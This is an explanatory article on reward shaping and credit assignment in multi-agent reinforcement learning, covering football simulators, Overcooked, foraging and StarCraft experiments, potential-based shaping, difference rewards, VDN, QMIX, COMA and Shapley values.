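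A team that keeps the ball suited Sun and colleagues, who wanted opponents with different styles for the main system to practise against. But the result also shows that a small bonus can change how a strong team plays, even when a whole match of possession is worth less than one goal. The main system had its own reward of 0.2 for winning the ball, and it still won the competition.

The results from Baghi and colleagues' rebuilt version of TiZero are more ambiguous. After about a week of training, its teams attempted around 31 passes but only 0.66 shots a match against a medium-strength scripted opponent. About 66% of the passes succeeded and about 5% of the shots went in. The teams therefore earned roughly 1 point a match from passing and 0.04 from goals, before subtracting anything their opponents earned.

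Those numbers could come from a team that has learned to pass for the sake of passing or from one that hasn't yet learned to attack. Baghi and colleagues don't blame the bonus, and they didn't train a version without it. The original TiZero trained for 45 days and averaged 3.42 goals a match against a range of opponents. If its passing bonus was the same, longer training was enough to make goals the main source of reward.

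### Three ways to reward possession

A designer can reward a team each time it gains the ball, reward gains and penalise losses equally, or reward every step of possession. All three favour teams that have the ball, but each creates a different loophole.

Suppose a team gets 0.2 each time it gains possession, loses nothing when it gives the ball away, and gets 1 for a goal. If it starts with the ball, then loses it and wins it back five times, it earns as much as it would for scoring but is left with only the possession it started with. The robot that kept touching the ball had a bonus of this type. A stronger opponent makes this harder to exploit because the team can't be sure of getting the ball back, but two learning teams might both collect the bonus by trading possession.

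If each loss of the ball carries a penalty of 0.2, the rewards from the five rounds add up to zero. Gains and losses must alternate, so without discounting, the total for a whole match can only be 0.2, 0 or −0.2, depending on who had the ball at the start and at the end. The team can therefore no longer build up reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the ball, but it becomes more reluctant to risk the ball, as the calculation for a shot showed. The larger the penalty, the greater this reluctance. At 0.2, a shot needs only about a 17% chance of scoring for its expected reward to be positive.

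A reward for every step of possession encourages delay, though it gives the team no reason to lose the ball on purpose. At 0.0003 per step, 100 extra steps of possession add almost 0.03 to the team's return. But with Sun and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9995, a goal 100 steps later counts about 5% less. For an attack with a 30% chance of scoring, waiting therefore reduces the expected value of the goal by about 0.015 and adds about twice that in possession reward. The team does better to wait unless the delay lowers its chance of scoring by about 1.5 percentage points or more.

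### A bonus that cancels out

Equal rewards and penalties are close to a more general solution from Ng and colleagues, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), known as its potential. When the agent moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For possession, Φ could be 0.2 when the team has the ball and 0 when it doesn't. For proximity, it could fall with a player's distance from the ball, so that the player earns something for each step closer and pays it back for each step away.

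To see what this does to training, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one as usual. The first step gives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the first term of the step before. The same thing happens at every later step, until only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't control the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the final term is zero, the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount. The original and shaped rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, however large the potentials are. No change of policy can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other, which is what Skalse and colleagues mean by hacking.

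Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, notes that without discounting, the potential of the end state must be zero. Otherwise, a team that finishes a match with the ball keeps the 0.2. Just before the final whistle, it would turn down any shot that meant giving up the ball and had less than a 20% chance of scoring. Setting the final potential to zero, whoever has the ball, takes back the 0.2 on the last step.

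Discounting shrinks the leftover term but may not remove it from short drills. Van Dommele used a discount factor of 0.993 in the drills, which leaves about 70% of the final potential if the episode ends after 50 steps. A programmer who ends an episode at a goal or when the ball goes out should therefore set the final potential to zero.

Klassen uses a bicycle example to show why the subtraction matters. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns a total of 1, and the cyclist can repeat this forever. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that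 rise by 3 with each position towards the goal, moving back also subtracts 3, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

Other football bonuses fail the same test. With a fixed reward per pass, two players can pass the ball back and forth until everyone is where they started and still gain reward. No potential based on the positions of the players and the ball could produce that reward. A reward for each step spent near the ball also fails, because a player can collect it by standing still. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast between rewarding an agent for its state and rewarding it for improving that state.

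A possession bonus with equal gains and losses adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, while the potential-based version multiplies the first term by the discount factor γ. The difference, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is a small extra reward for every step with the ball. For Sun and colleagues, who use a bonus of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9995, it is 0.0001 per step, the same as TiZero's explicit possession bonus. Over a full match, it adds up to at most the reward for 0.3 goals.

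### Pass or chase

In a team, a bonus can cause trouble even when it is too small to make bad play worth more than good play. For example, in a made-up game with two attackers, one has the ball and either passes or shoots. At the same moment, the other either runs into space or chases the ball. The table gives the probability of a goal, which is also each player's expected reward.

| | Teammate runs | Teammate chases |
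|---|---|---|
| Holder passes | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Holder shoots | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and it is pure if no player chooses at random. Passing to a runner is a pure equilibrium, because the chance of a goal would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 if the holder shot instead, or to 0.02 if the teammate chased. It is the only one, because the teammate does better by running whatever the holder does, and the holder then does best by passing.

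Suppose the designer adds a 0.05 reward for the teammate when it chases. If the holder shoots, the teammate gets 0.13 for chasing and 0.10 for running, so chasing is better. If the teammate chases, the holder has a 0.08 chance of a goal from shooting and 0.02 from passing, so shooting is better. Shooting while the teammate chases therefore becomes a second equilibrium, in which the team scores on 8% of its attacks instead of 30%.

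Any bonus above 0.02 has this effect, because the teammate loses only 0.02 by chasing when the holder shoots. Passing to a runner remains an equilibrium until the bonus exceeds 0.28. If the designer adds the bonus to the value of the whole attack, passing to a runner is still the best plan until the bonus reaches 0.22. A designer who checked only that a goal was worth much more than the bonus would have approved the 0.05 bonus.

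Players don't always move towards the second equilibrium. With a bonus of 0.05, the teammate prefers to chase only if the holder passes less than about 12% of the time, and the holder prefers to shoot only if the teammate chases more than about 77% of the time. If both start by choosing each action half the time, the holder would do better by passing more and the teammate by running more.

But untrained players are also bad at passing. Suppose at first so few passes arrive that passing to a runner leads to a goal only 5% of the time. The holder then does better by shooting, whatever the teammate does, and the bonus means the teammate does better by chasing the ball. Once both have learned those habits, getting better at passing doesn't help, because an occasional pass to a teammate who is chasing the ball still leads to a goal only 2% of the time.

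Without the bonus, the teammate would have kept running even while the holder was shooting, since running gives a 10% chance of a goal and chasing gives 8%. Once the players could pass well enough, an occasional pass would have improved the team's chance of scoring, and the holder would have learned to pass more. In this example, the bonus is harmful because it stops the teammate from making the run that would have made passing worthwhile.

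### What the guarantee covers in a team

Potential-based shaping prevents the bonus from creating that second equilibrium. The teammate would get 0.05 for reaching the ball and lose that 0.05 when the attack ended. If we ignore discounting over such a short time, the bonus would total zero, so passing to a runner would again be the only equilibrium.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, even if the designer gives each agent a different potential. The equilibria stay the same because, when the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of every policy an agent could choose by the same amount, which leaves each agent's best response unchanged.

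*Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011) applied this kind of shaping to a smaller football task, in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers. Possession is safer to reward there than in a full match, because keeping the ball is the team's objective.

The guarantee does not cover which equilibrium the agents will reach. If shooting while the teammate ran had led to a goal only 7% of the time, then shooting while the teammate chased, at 8%, would have been an equilibrium even without a bonus. Potential-based shaping would have preserved both equilibria. But it changes which actions look good early in training, so a potential that draws players to the ball could steer them into the worse equilibrium.

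Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which would leave the agent with almost nothing to learn. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. A potential that treats all possession alike gives no guidance about what to do with the ball, and one that rewards the wrong positions can slow learning.

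That matters because designers stop training after a limited time. The guarantee compares the policies that agents could eventually learn, not those they have learned after a week. A team whose training stops early might still move towards the ball because its first rewards were for doing that.

Potential-based shaping does not fix faults in the reward it is added to. If a designer had added this shaping to the StarCraft reward for damage, the Stalkers would still have earned more by letting the Zealots' shields regenerate.

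## Can the wrong agent get the credit even when the team total is right?

Yes, this can happen if each agent learns from its own reward. Urgun and Gungor tested this in Overcooked by changing who received a bonus while keeping the team's total the same. When two cooks shared the bonus, they learned to make soup together. When all of it went to whichever cook performed the rewarded step, the pair delivered almost no valid soup.

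### A kitchen that neither cook can run alone

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to research as a test of teamwork. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for a reward of 20.

In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the supplier, who can reach the onions and dishes, from the cook, who can reach the pots and the serving area. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), this is hard to learn because the supplier earns nothing until the cook knows what to do with an onion, but the cook can't practise until the supplier hands some over, which rarely happens by chance. When Urgun and Gungor trained agents on the delivery reward alone, all five runs ended with a return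 of zero.

The built-in bonuses are supposed to help with this, but each goes only to the agent who performs the step. Only the cook can reach the pot, so only the cook can earn the bonuses for adding an ingredient and picking up a soup. The supplier can earn the bonus for a dish but gets nothing for passing an onion.

### The same bonus with a different recipient

Urgun and Gungor trained the agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and gave each agent its own reward. They made two comparisons, each with five training runs per condition and 30 test episodes per run. The returns below count only delivery rewards.

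The first comparison used the built-in bonuses. In one condition, the agent that performed the step received the whole bonus. In the other, which Urgun and Gungor call the manual reward, the two agents shared it.

The second used a reward that a language model had made by repairing the built-in one. This reward split the bonus for each useful ingredient, giving 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Urgun and Gungor then gave the cook all 6 and left the other terms unchanged. They replayed all 120,000 steps of the final tests to check that the team's total bonus was the same under both rules.

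| Reward | Return with shared credit | Return with credit to the acting agent only | Fall in return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 65.6 | 0.4 | 65.2 (40.9 to 91.6) |
| Repaired | About 68 | 0.4 | 67.7 (52.5 to 83.6) |

A return of 65.6 equals a little over three valid soups per episode, while a return of 0.4 equals three in total across all 150 episodes. Taking away the supplier's share lowered the return in every run. With the repaired reward, taking it away also cut useful placements from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

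### Why the supplier stops supplying

Urgun and Gungor think the supplier stopped passing ingredients because it no longer got a share of the credit for them. But the supplier still had other reasons to help, since it received half of every delivery reward and, under the repaired reward, a bonus when the cook collected a valid soup.

But those rewards come late and depend on the cook. The supplier's half of a delivery reward is 10, or about 3.3 for each of the three onions. The shared placement bonus gives the supplier 1.5 as soon as the cook puts an onion in the pot. If we ignore discounting and the other bonuses, the delivery reward is worth as much only when an onion in the pot has about a 45% chance of ending up in a valid, delivered soup. With untrained agents, the chance is far lower. The supplier therefore has little reason to pass onions, the cook gets little practice, and the chance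 stays low.

This makes the supplier a lazy agent because it lacks a signal. Both agents would earn more by cooperating, but the supplier has almost no experience from which it could learn this.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) analyses a simpler case of the same problem. An agent that visits one location unlocks a reward that any agent can collect at another. The visit earns nothing, so an agent that unlocks the reward for another agent learns nothing from it unless the two agents share rewards. The paper proves that in some environments, enlarging the team makes an agent more likely to be rewarded for this kind of action.

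### A separate fault in what the bonus rewarded

The built-in scheme also rewarded the wrong events, since the cook earned the pickup bonus even for an invalid soup. Agents trained with this scheme delivered only invalid soups, most of which contained a single onion.

The two faults probably made each other worse. A one-onion soup earns the cook 8, with 3 for the onion and 5 for the pickup. A three-onion soup earns 24, with 9 for the onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 as the cook's half of the delivery reward. Both work out to 8 per onion. When onions are scarce, the cook therefore gains nothing by waiting for three, and discounting makes waiting slightly worse. Onions are likely to be scarce when the supplier earns nothing for passing them.

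Sharing the bonuses did not fully correct this. Agents trained with the manual reward still delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, compared with 0.17 for agents trained with the repaired reward.

### Measuring a reward before repairing it

Urgun and Gungor built two measurements to find these faults, and fixed both before they began searching for a better reward.

The action-preference gap is the reward an agent would get for an undesirable action minus the reward it would get for staying where it is. A positive gap means the reward encourages the action. Under the built-in bonuses, the gap was +5 for picking up an invalid soup and 0 for starting an incomplete recipe.

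The second measurement is the credit each agent receives for each type of coordination event. It groups steps by what they do for the joint task, such as putting a useful ingredient in the pot, and records each agent's share of the bonus. This can show that a supplier gets no share of the placement bonus. The gap can't show this because it measures only one action by one agent.

A language model used these measurements to rewrite the reward as a short program, in two rounds with two candidates each. The table shows results from one training run per version.

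| Version of the reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalise invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: also share placement credit | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: correct the pickup gap | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: also credit the supplier for a valid soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

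The penalties removed the cook's incentive to make invalid soups, but the supplier still had no reason to pass onions, so the agents made no soup at all.

The version that shared placement credit raised the return to 110.7. It also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, so this result alone doesn't prove that sharing caused the increase. The recipient test is better evidence because in it Urgun and Gungor changed only who received the placement credit.

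Moving the pickup gap from +0.01 to −0.01 hardly affected the return. The version with the most strongly negative gaps had a return of zero, and the one with the highest return made more invalid soups than the version just before it. The gap can show that the reward wrongly encourages an action, but not whether the agents will learn the task.

The score of 128.7 was also too optimistic. Urgun and Gungor chose the last version because it scored highest in development, then trained it again with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Its return averaged 87.2 over one set of five seeds and about 68 over another. We should expect some of that drop after picking the highest score from a few noisy runs.

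### Walking to the nearest food

The third task was Level-Based Foraging, where two agents sometimes have to stand next to the same food item to lift it. The manual reward had a proximity term that gave each agent credit for approaching the food nearest to it.

The food nearest an agent was not always the item the team needed to collect together. When an agent approached its own nearest food but the team moved away from the common target, the manual reward averaged +0.056. Progress towards the common target earned only +0.031. The wrong move therefore earned almost twice as much as the right one. The repaired reward gave −0.010 for the wrong move and +0.086 for the right one.

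| Reward in foraging | Normalised return | Episodes with all food collected |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.704 | 46.0% |
| Manual | 0.664 | 43.3% |
| Repaired | 0.882 | 75.3% |

The manual reward sped up learning. Averaged over all of training, its return was nearly twice that of the task reward alone. By the end, its return was slightly lower, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs.

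The failure was also much milder in foraging than in the kitchen. Foraging agents could learn from the task reward without any bonus, so they still had a useful signal when a bonus was badly directed. In Forced Coordination, the agents learned nothing from the delivery reward alone and relied on the bonuses for almost all of their early guidance.

### How much of this is certain?

The effect of changing the recipient is the best-supported result. It appeared with two rewards, and both intervals are far from zero. But Urgun and Gungor tested it in only one kitchen layout, which they chose partly because neither agent could work alone there. They also used a second layout, Asymmetric Advantages, but did not compare shared with unshared bonuses in it.

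It is less certain that the repaired reward is better than sharing the built-in bonuses. In Forced Coordination, its average return was 21.6 higher than the manual reward's, but the 95% interval runs from −8.8 to 50.3. Sharing alone may account for most of the improvement over the built-in scheme.

The evidence that the two measurements helped is mixed. In Forced Coordination, the reward that the same language model produced without them led to a return of only 37.3, but the interval for the difference, 5.9 to 93.9, is very wide. In Asymmetric Advantages, the returns were almost the same, 380.4 with the measurements and 372.1 without, because the model identified the recipe problem either way. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so chance could explain part of any difference. They used five seeds, teams of two and one language model.

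The recipient makes no difference to methods that train on the sum of the agents' rewards.

Unshared bonuses don't always prevent cooperation. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a later paper by one of the same researchers, used the same built-in bonuses in a different Overcooked simulator and again gave each one only to the agent who performed the step. This time, agents in Forced Coordination learned to deliver soups.

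This may be because training was much longer, at about five million steps, and each agent received the full 20 for a delivery instead of half. With the full 20, a three-onion soup would earn the cook about 11.3 per onion, compared with 8 for a one-onion soup, so it would be worth waiting for all three onions. The supplier would also earn twice as much from a delivered soup, about 6.7 per onion. A large enough reward for the team objective can therefore make up for badly divided bonuses, at least when the agents train long enough to find it.

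Urgun's language model still produced a reward that raised the return by 58.2% in that kitchen. That reward changed more than how credit was shared, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the sharing. In a draft reward for a StarCraft-style battle, the model removed penalties for each unit's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. Wins rose from 22 to 238 in 256 episodes, but this was one training run, and we again can't separate the effect of sharing credit from the other changes.

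### Credit for the robot nearest the ball

In a much older experiment, *Learning Roles*, Balch (1997) tested a proximity rule in football. Teams of four simulated robots trained against a fixed, hand-coded team of three forwards and a goalkeeper. Each robot learned when to use three ready-made skills: moving to the ball, getting behind it, and staying in the back third of the field.

Under the shared rule, every robot received 1 when the team scored and −1 when it conceded. The individual rule gave that reward only to the robot closest to the ball at that moment. Total reward is four times as large under the shared rule, but multiplying every reward by four doesn't change which policy is best.

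Teams trained with the shared rule beat the hand-coded team 6 goals to 4 on average, while teams trained with the individual rule lost to it 4 to 6. In all ten trials with the individual rule, all four robots became forwards and none defended. With the shared rule, every team ended up with one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two robots that always tried to get behind the ball.

Balch explains that the individual rule makes defending unattractive. A goalkeeper is often the closest robot when the opponents score, so it takes the penalty, but it is almost never the closest when its own team scores. It is penalized for goals that better play further up the field might have prevented, and it gets no credit for its saves.

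Robots did learn faster under the individual rule. After 100 games, they changed their policies about 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.25 under the shared rule. The individual reward followed each robot's own actions more closely, so the robots settled sooner, but on a worse way to play.

### When individual credit works better

Balch found the opposite in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, which trained teams of up to eight simulated robots to collect coloured objects and take them to the matching bins. Teams did better when only the robot that delivered an object received the reward than when every robot did. Balch suggests that the results differ because football requires a team, while a single robot can forage by itself.

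He also tried adding bonuses for picking up an object and carrying it towards a bin. The robots learned faster but ended up performing about as well as those rewarded individually for deliveries alone. In Level-Based Foraging, the hand-written bonuses in the manual reward also sped up learning without improving the final score.

How the credit is divided sometimes makes little difference. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared team rewards with individual rewards in the arcade game Space Invaders, using one run of each method for each type of reward. Neither MAPPO nor the methods in which each agent learns independently did much worse with team rewards. Players in Space Invaders can shoot invaders without help, so none of them is in the supplier's position.

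Individual rewards can create conflicts even when each agent could do the work alone. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes two agents collecting resources, each rewarded for what it collects. An agent may do best by first taking the resources closest to the other agent and leaving those near itself for later, even if the team takes longer to finish.

Sharing a reward also causes problems. According to the same work, the larger the team, the harder it is for each agent to tell how its own actions affected the common reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a football example in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If one player runs off the pitch and all the players share the penalty, the others are penalised for something they didn't do.

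Sharing a reward can also encourage free-riding, where an agent leaves the work to others. An agent that shares the reward but is penalized for its own effort has a reason to do less. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained independently with PPO on collaborative tasks consistently learned to free-ride, which also made them worse at working with new partners.

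A designer can combine team rewards with individual ones. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), a group of agents earned over 30% more when its members partly pursued personal or smaller-group goals than when they all pursued the goal of the whole group. Wang and colleagues instead train two policies for each agent. One learns from the individual bonuses and explores the game, while the other learns from the team reward. The team policy stays close to the individual one early in training, and the individual policy moves towards the team policy later. They report better results than from adding the two rewards together, including when the bonuses were misleading.

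OpenAI's researchers varied the degree of sharing while training a system that eventually beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the rule as

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is what player i earned, ρ̄ is the team average, and τ is a setting called team spirit. At 0, players keep what they earn, and at 1, they all get the average. The team's total is the same at every setting, as in the Overcooked test.

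The system learned fastest with no sharing very early in training, but settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a simple scripted player scores about 105, no sharing was best only up to about 125, and 0.5 was best at 150 and 175. The version that beat the champions scored 254. The researchers expected full sharing to be best at that level because it matches the team's goal, but they compared the settings only early in training.

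They attribute this to the clearer feedback that individual rewards give players learning basic skills. A Dota player can practise many of those skills without waiting for a teammate. The supplier in Forced Coordination can't, because an onion on the counter is worth nothing until the cook uses it.

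## Is learned credit assignment any better?

Learned credit assignment uses training data to estimate which agents helped, instead of relying on the designer's guess. The estimate can also be wrong, so a fair comparison with hand-written rules needs one standard for both. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed one around 2000 for rewarding members of a group. Under their standard, an agent that raises its own reward should also raise the team objective, and it should be able to tell how its own action affected that reward.

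### The difference reward

One way to meet the first condition is to compare what happened with what would have happened if a single agent had acted differently. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with a default in place of agent i's action)

where G is the team objective and z lists what all the agents did. The default might be standing still.

When the three robots try to lift food, two succeed together and the third is too weak to help, so the team earns 1. If either strong robot had stood still, the team would have earned 0, so each of them has a difference reward of 1. If the weak robot had stood still, the team would still have earned 1, so its difference reward is 0. Unlike the shared reward, the difference reward doesn't reinforce the weak robot's useless attempt.

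To see why this reward moves with the team objective, suppose agent i switches actions while the other agents keep theirs. The first term changes by as much as the team objective does. The second term stays the same because it contains the default instead of agent i's action. The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly the same amount as the team objective. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, this holds for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on agent i's action.

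### Factoredness in the pass-or-chase game

Factoredness measures the first condition on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of pairs in which the agent's reward and the team objective move in the same direction, out of all pairs of situations that differ only in that agent's action.

In the pass-or-chase game, the teammate has two such pairs, one for each choice the holder can make. The table shows what happens when the teammate switches from running to chasing. The difference reward uses chasing as its default action.

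| Holder's choice | Chance of a goal | Teammate's reward with a 0.05 chasing bonus | Teammate's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.30 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0 |
| Shoot | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.02 → 0 |

With the bonus, the teammate's reward agrees with the team objective only when the holder passes, so factoredness is 1/2. The difference reward agrees with the objective in both rows, which raises factoredness to 1.

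The measure is coarse, since any bonus between 0.02 and 0.28 gives the same 1/2 and any larger bonus gives 0. It also counts every situation equally, including those that rarely come up in play.

A plain shared reward also has a factoredness of 1, because each agent's reward is the team objective. It is weak on the second condition.

### Learnability

Learnability is how much an agent's reward depends on its own action rather than on everyone else's. Suppose a team scores on 10% of its attacks when the right winger stands still and on 12% when the winger runs. If the winger sees only whether the team scored, it takes roughly 2,000 attacks of each kind before the gap of two percentage points is twice its standard error.

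A difference reward can find the gap much faster if the simulator can replay the same attack, with the same random bounces, and change only what the winger does. In most attacks the run makes no difference, so the winger gets 0. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that the subtraction removes some of the noise from the other agents.

The two conditions can conflict. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a designer can't in general have perfect learnability and perfect factoredness together. A reward for touching the ball depends almost entirely on the player who receives it, so it is easy to learn from, but it can encourage play that makes scoring less likely. Balch's robots settled on a strategy faster when only the robot nearest the ball got the credit, but the strategy was worse.

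The choice of default also affects learnability. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* compares two options. Under mild approximations, subtracting the result for the agent's average action gives the best learnability, but that result is harder to calculate. Subtracting the result for a fixed default is easier, and usually still gives a reward that is far more learnable than a shared one.

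Either way, assigning credit requires working out what would have happened if a player had acted differently. In a football match of 3,000 steps, one replay for each of ten outfield players at each step would take 30,000 replays. If each ran from that step to the final whistle, the total would be about 45 million simulated steps. Most methods therefore estimate the counterfactual result, which introduces errors of its own.

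Even an exact difference reward can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, the team delivers nothing until the cook learns to use onions. Before then, the team scores zero whether or not the supplier hands over an onion, so the supplier's difference reward is also zero.

### What a sum can learn

VDN, the plain sum from Sunehag and colleagues, is the simplest way to learn credit:

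Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as crediting each agent according to how well its state and action predict the team's return. But a state and action can predict the return without causing it, as possession can in football.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out when the gap closes. They solved for the individual values that best fit the training data. When every agent can see the full state, and leaving out a term that doesn't affect any choice of action, the solution is

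Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average target when agent i takes aᵢ) − (n − 1)/n × (average target overall)

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, n is the number of agents, and both averages are over the agents' actions in the data. The formula is close to a difference reward whose default is the agent's usual behaviour. The fraction (n − 1)/n makes the agents' average credits sum to the average target. If every joint action earned 1, an ordinary difference reward would give each agent 0, while VDN would give each agent 1/n.

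The result requires that the agents chose their actions independently while collecting the data, with some chance of every action, and that each agent's observation reveals the underlying state. The second assumption fails in StarCraft, where units see only their surroundings. Wang, Ren and colleagues think a similar formula is unlikely to exist without these assumptions.

In the pass-or-chase game, if all four combinations are equally common in the data, passing averages 0.16 and shooting 0.09. Running averages 0.20 and chasing 0.05. VDN therefore learns to pass and to run, which is correct, but its estimates for the four combinations are all wrong because a sum can't express that a pass is good only if the teammate runs.

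### What a monotonic mixture can learn

QMIX, the learned mixture from Rashid and colleagues, relaxes the sum:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), where raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot

This restriction means that an agent's actions must keep the same order whatever its teammates do. But for the holder, passing is better than shooting if the teammate runs and worse if the teammate chases. At best, QMIX can rate the two as equal when the teammate chases.

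| Joint action | True chance of a goal | Closest fit for VDN | Closest fit for QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, run | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.30 |
| Pass, chase | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| Shoot, run | 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.10 |
| Shoot, chase | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

VDN and QMIX both still pick the best pair here, but they no longer do if the mistake is more harmful. Suppose a pass to a chasing teammate often leads to a counter-attack, so its value is −0.40 instead of 0.02. On the same evenly mixed data, passing now averages −0.05, so VDN ranks shooting above passing, as does the closest fit for QMIX.

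Changes in the data can correct this as training goes on. Running is still much better than chasing on average, so the teammate learns to run. Once it runs more than about 71% of the time, passing has the higher average again. Wang, Ren and colleagues proved more generally that VDN has at least one stable solution in which the agents act optimally, if the data come from the agents' current behaviour with only a little random exploration.

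VDN's value estimates may not converge if it learns from the wrong data. In a small game with two agents, two states and a discount factor above 0.8, they grow without limit when the data come from random play. In tests on nine StarCraft battles, where the methods learned from fixed records of an earlier team's training, VDN did poorly, while QPLEX and QTRAN, which can represent far more kinds of team value, did much better. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists this dependence on the form of the decomposition as a weakness of value-decomposition methods in general.

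### COMA and the average action

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses a critic, a network that estimates the team's return from the state and all the agents' actions. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. The credit for agent i's action is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with a′ᵢ in place of aᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the actions that agent i could have taken, and πᵢ gives the probability of each. This is the difference reward with the agent's average action as the default, except that a learned estimate replaces the replay.

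If the teammate runs half the time and the holder passes, running gets a credit of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 and chasing gets −0.14. If the holder shoots, running gets 0.01 and chasing gets −0.01. COMA can represent how one player's best choice depends on the other's because its critic takes both actions as input.

But the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the agents may rarely take, and the number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. COMA also changes only one agent's action at a time. If two robots must lift together and neither is lifting, nothing is achieved when only one of them switches to lifting, so even an exact critic would give lifting no credit.

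### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, imagines the agents joining the team one by one in a random order. An agent's credit is the average amount that it adds on joining:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum covers every group C of the other agents, |C| is the size of the group, and v is what a group can achieve.

The Shapley value handles redundancy better than a difference reward. If any two of three robots could lift an item and all three do, removing one changes nothing, so all three difference rewards are zero. The Shapley value gives each robot a third of the credit. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends it to games with many steps and lists four properties that make it a fair division: the credits add up to the team's value, an agent that adds nothing gets nothing, equal agents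 get equal credit, and credit reflects contribution.

Fair division doesn't guarantee factoredness, though. Suppose that without the holder, the teammate would score 10% of the time by chasing and never by running. If the holder shoots, switching from running to chasing lowers the team's chance of a goal by 0.02 but raises the teammate's Shapley value by 0.04, because half of that value depends on what the teammate could do alone.

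Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For one player in a team of eleven, the formula compares 1,024 groups of teammates with and without that player, so practical methods sample a few. Someone also has to decide what v should be for a football team with eight players missing, since there are no matches to learn it from.

Tests of learned credit can rely on the same assumptions that learned credit was supposed to replace. In a predator-prey game, Wang's thesis compares each predator's credit with how close that predator is to the prey. Proximity may be a fair guide in a simple chase, but a predator that cuts off an escape route from a distance would deserve more credit than proximity alone would give it.

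### The StarCraft results from 2019

Samvelyan and colleagues tested several of these methods on 14 StarCraft battles. They also wrote a script that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then moves on to the next. The script is a full policy based on proximity, not a credit rule, but it shows roughly how well a hand-written idea can do. The last column below is the average of the win rates they report for each battle.

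| Method | Credit | Wins on 3s_vs_5z | Average wins over 14 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Learned mixing weights | 87% | 65% |
| VDN | Plain sum | 91% | 53% |
| Independent Q-learning | Each agent learns alone from the team reward | 45% | 31% |
| Script | None | 0% | 19% |
| COMA | Comparison with the average action | 0% | 18% |

The best evidence for learned credit is the gap between VDN and independent Q-learning, since both learn action values from the same team reward. VDN won twice as often on 3s_vs_5z. But in bane_vs_bane, where 24 units fight 24, independent Q-learning won 99% of the time, VDN 94% and QMIX 85%.

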